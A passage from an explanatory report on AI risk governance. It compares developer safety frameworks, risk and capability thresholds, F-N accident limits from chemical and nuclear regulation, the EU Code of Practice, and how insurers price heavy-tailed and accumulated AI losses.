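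The frameworks that come closest to ranking risks scored poorly overall. Cohere scored highest, 75%, for prioritizing the most severe and probable risks, because it rates harms by likelihood and severity from low to very high. It came last overall with 8%, and it leaves out nuclear threats and self-replicating AI because it considers research on them immature. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but does not seem to connect the result to any scenario of how harm would happen. If the three factors are scores rather than measurements, the product has the same defect as multiplied scores in a risk matrix.

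These results cover only what companies publish, and a company may do more or less than that in practice. The evaluators work at SaferAI, which builds quantitative risk models and helped write one of the 12 frameworks (G42's), which may explain why their criteria reward numbers. They also assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its 2026 rewrite. Still, the finding about probabilities can be checked against the frameworks themselves and does not depend on how strictly the evaluators marked.

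Some companies also consider how much risk they add to what their competitors already pose. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic might have lowered its safeguards if another developer had released similar abilities without them, because Anthropic would then add little risk. Suppose the first model without safeguards creates a 2% annual chance of catastrophe and each further one adds 0.3 percentage points. Four more developers could each call their own addition small, but together they would raise the chance to 3.2%.

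In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation decides what risk is acceptable before it analyses any particular danger. Most AI developers have instead started with the abilities that worry them, so the level of risk they accept has to be inferred from the safeguards they choose.

### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) propose risk thresholds as a remedy in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. A risk threshold directly specifies how much risk is too much. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

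"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check, since nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. It therefore recommends that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. It also argues that regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear.

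In a hypothetical example, a company decides that its model may add at most a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its analysts expect two serious attempts a year by people using the model. To stay within the limit without safeguards, the model can raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one in 20,000. The company sets its capability threshold at the test score where specialists think the model would exceed that figure.

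Above the threshold, safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would allow an increase of up to one in 200. The company therefore has a target for its safeguards as well as a threshold for the ability. None of the 12 frameworks sets such a measurable target for safeguards against misuse. If the analysts should have expected 20 attempts instead of two, both limits are ten times too high.

This risk threshold is an exceedance frequency, so an attack that kills 2,000 people counts the same as one that kills 2 million. A company could fix this by setting several thresholds, with lower probabilities for larger death tolls, as regulators of other industries already do.

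### Limits on the frequency of deadly accidents

Regulators of chemical and nuclear plants often use an F-N curve, which plots the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least N people. It is an exceedance curve with deaths in place of money. A plant meets the standard if its whole curve lies below a limit line.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this limit to other death tolls by requiring an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times as rare. The Dutch guideline for chemical plants limits the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people to 10⁻³/N² a year, for N of at least 10, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times as rare.

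| Accident that kills at least | British line, once in | Dutch guideline, once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 100 people | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| 1,000 people | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects accidents that kill 100 or more people to have a frequency below one in 100,000 a year at a nuclear site. Its long-term objective is one in 10 million a year.

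The British line holds frequency times deaths constant, so it treats 100 accidents with ten deaths each like one accident with 1,000 deaths. The steeper Dutch line treats the single large accident as 100 times worse. One defence of the Dutch line is that a disaster on that scale does damage beyond the deaths, such as destroying a town. The objection is that a government following it may spend more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one.

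Heavy tails are another reason to draw a steep line. Suppose a plant's accidents sit exactly on the British line. Accidents that kill at least ten people then cause about 0.06 expected deaths a year if none can kill more than 1,000, and about 0.2 if the only cap is the world's population. With no cap, the expected toll is infinite. On the steeper Dutch line, the same accidents cause 0.0002 expected deaths a year, even with no cap. A line steeper than 1/N keeps the expected loss finite, and regulators can draw it without knowing how large an accident could be.

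A steep line also exposes dangers that a single threshold would miss. For example, a plant might have an accident with ten or more deaths once in 10 million years, 100 times as rarely as the Dutch guideline allows. If α is 1.1, the plant still fails the guideline for accidents with more than about 1,700 deaths. It may be impossible to show this, because the evidence would have to come from engineering models.

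Catastrophic AI risk would demand even more of such models. For an accident that kills a million people, the British line allows one in 100 million years and the Dutch formula one in a quadrillion. No evaluation could show that an AI system meets either limit. Regulators would also have to decide whether a limit applies to each AI model or to all of them together. A chemical plant is one site, but if 100 AI models each stayed just within a limit of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1% a year.

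F-N limits mainly sort plants into acceptable and unacceptable. A regulator could rank plants by how far they exceed the limit, but the order may depend on the number of deaths, N. The plant in the example is at 1% of the Dutch limit for accidents with ten deaths and at five times the limit for accidents with 10,000.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks from the most advanced models, including loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction.

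Companies that sign the Code agree to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm, and then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods, but as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, it doesn't define them, and experts have not agreed on what they are.

The Code lets a developer give the estimate as a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that combines a word for probability with a word for impact, a matrix with ranges of percentages and euros, or a probability distribution. Developers can therefore comply before good numbers exist, but a regulator could receive "critical" from one company and "1–5%, €1–10 billion" from another and have no way to tell which risk is larger.

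Developers then use the estimate to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must define tiers of risk, at least partly in terms of what a model can do, and explain why a model in each tier is or isn't acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin, judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately, and proceed only if the result is acceptable. The Code has added estimates of probability and severity to a system of capability thresholds, but it sets no maximum probability and does not ask developers to rank the risks.

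METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, follows the same sequence, with separate parts for identifying, analysing and accepting risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the same purpose, defines systemic risks as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

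California requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The state fines a company for breaking its own rules, so vague rules make a fine less likely.

Capability thresholds may eventually apply to the whole industry. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had proposed shared thresholds, which each developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. Developers would first have to show that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. Shared thresholds would address the problem of companies lowering their standards to match each other, but they would not rank the risks.

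### How insurers price heavy tails

Insurers can't stop at deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because they have to charge for it. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, a paper that applies actuarial methods to software subscriptions, sets out the two standard conditions. If L is the insurer's total loss in a period, P its premium income and R its reserve, then

P ≥ (1 + η) × E[L]

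Pr(L > P + R) ≤ ε

The premiums must cover the expected loss plus a safety margin η, and the chance of running out of money must be no more than a chosen small probability ε.

A heavy tail makes both conditions hard to check, so insurers limit what they will pay. Risk B in the earlier examples causes one event every ten years, with a smallest loss of $10 million. The table shows the expected annual payout in millions of dollars for the range of α that might be estimated from 100 past events.

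| Most the policy pays per event | α = 1.3 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| $1 billion | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| $10 billion | 3.9 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| No limit | 4.3 | 11.0 | infinite |

With a $100 million limit, a mistake about α changes the expected payout by at most about a third, and an insurer can cover that error by charging a little more. With a $10 billion limit, the highest expected payout is nearly three times the lowest. Without a limit, no premium is certain to be enough.

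The reserve can cost more than the expected payout. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. For B with an α of 1.1, that means covering a loss of about $152 million. If investors want a 10% return on this capital, the reserve adds $15 million a year to the price of a policy with a $10 billion limit and an expected payout of $6 million. The reserve would still be far too small for the largest claims. Gomes suggests using Expected Shortfall instead when losses are heavy-tailed, which would raise the requirement for B to about $670 million.

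Insurance premiums rank risks, unlike capability thresholds and F-N limits. But a premium reflects only the part of each loss that the insurer has agreed to pay and the insurer's cost of capital. For catastrophic AI risk, most of the expected loss may lie above the policy limit and therefore not affect premiums.

#### Losses that arrive together

Pooling policies reduces the capital an insurer needs per policy only if claims are largely independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once, which insurers call accumulation risk.

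Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $1 million, and expects ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, it needs about $19 million to cover them in all but one year in 200. If instead the claims come only from a fault in a shared model, which has a 3% chance of occurring each year and affects a third of the customers, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $333 million. For uncapped losses with an α of 1 or less, pooling can increase the capital needed per policy even without a shared fault.

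Much of this exposure is hidden in the many cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may owe money for AI losses they never priced. In a survey cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

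Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers cover AI agents explicitly but, for now, exclude accumulation risks they cannot insure, such as losses from a failure at the company that supplies the model. It argues that cover could reach billions of dollars per business by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

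Insurers exclude some losses because they could be enormous. This is reasonable for a company that has to stay solvent, but whether a loss is insurable is not a measure of its importance.

#### Stress scenarios

When there is no usable estimate of how often a loss occurs, regulators can ask insurers what a specified disaster would cost them, as the US government did for a radioactive car bomb. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that British and American authorities commission similar scenarios for AI. The results would show which insurers have too much exposure to the same AI model. They would rank the scenarios only by size of loss, so an insurer would still need probabilities to decide which scenario requires more capital.

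*R-BED* applies a similar idea to a single AI system. An organisation reports expected loss, loss under stress and tail loss separately, without combining them into one score. A potential harm that is severe or irreversible triggers stricter rules even if a safeguard makes it unlikely. This stops organisations from dismissing a possible disaster because its probability is low, but nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

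#### Who pays for the largest losses

Ordinary insurance will not cover the failure of a country's infrastructure or the loss of control over an AI system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests alternatives, including a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. The terms of a catastrophe bond must describe the disaster in advance, because investors lose their money if it occurs.

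Nuclear power offers a precedent for combining pools and caps. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a nuclear site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to roughly $166 million per reactor. The industry's total liability is capped at about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any costs above that.

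The industry pays much of the money in this scheme only after an accident, so it can promise the money without agreeing on an expected loss. But the total is less than a tenth of the estimated $170 billion cost of Fukushima. AI developers would also find it harder to share the cost, since there are about 95 reactors in the United States and far fewer leading developers. Ten companies would have to promise $1.6 billion each to reach the same total. Their models may also have similar flaws, so several companies could face claims in the same year.

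The government would probably pay for losses too large for any insurance pool to cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which delayed construction and grounded aircraft. The US government then agreed to share the largest terrorism losses, under a programme now capped at $100 billion a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that if insurers withdrew in the same way after an AI catastrophe, one that did only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output.

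A government backstop agreed in advance could prevent that second round of losses, but it would also shift the most extreme losses to taxpayers. If the government charged developers nothing for this protection, they would have less reason to prevent the losses it covers. To charge a fair price, the government would have to estimate the expected loss from the same risks that private insurers had declined to cover.
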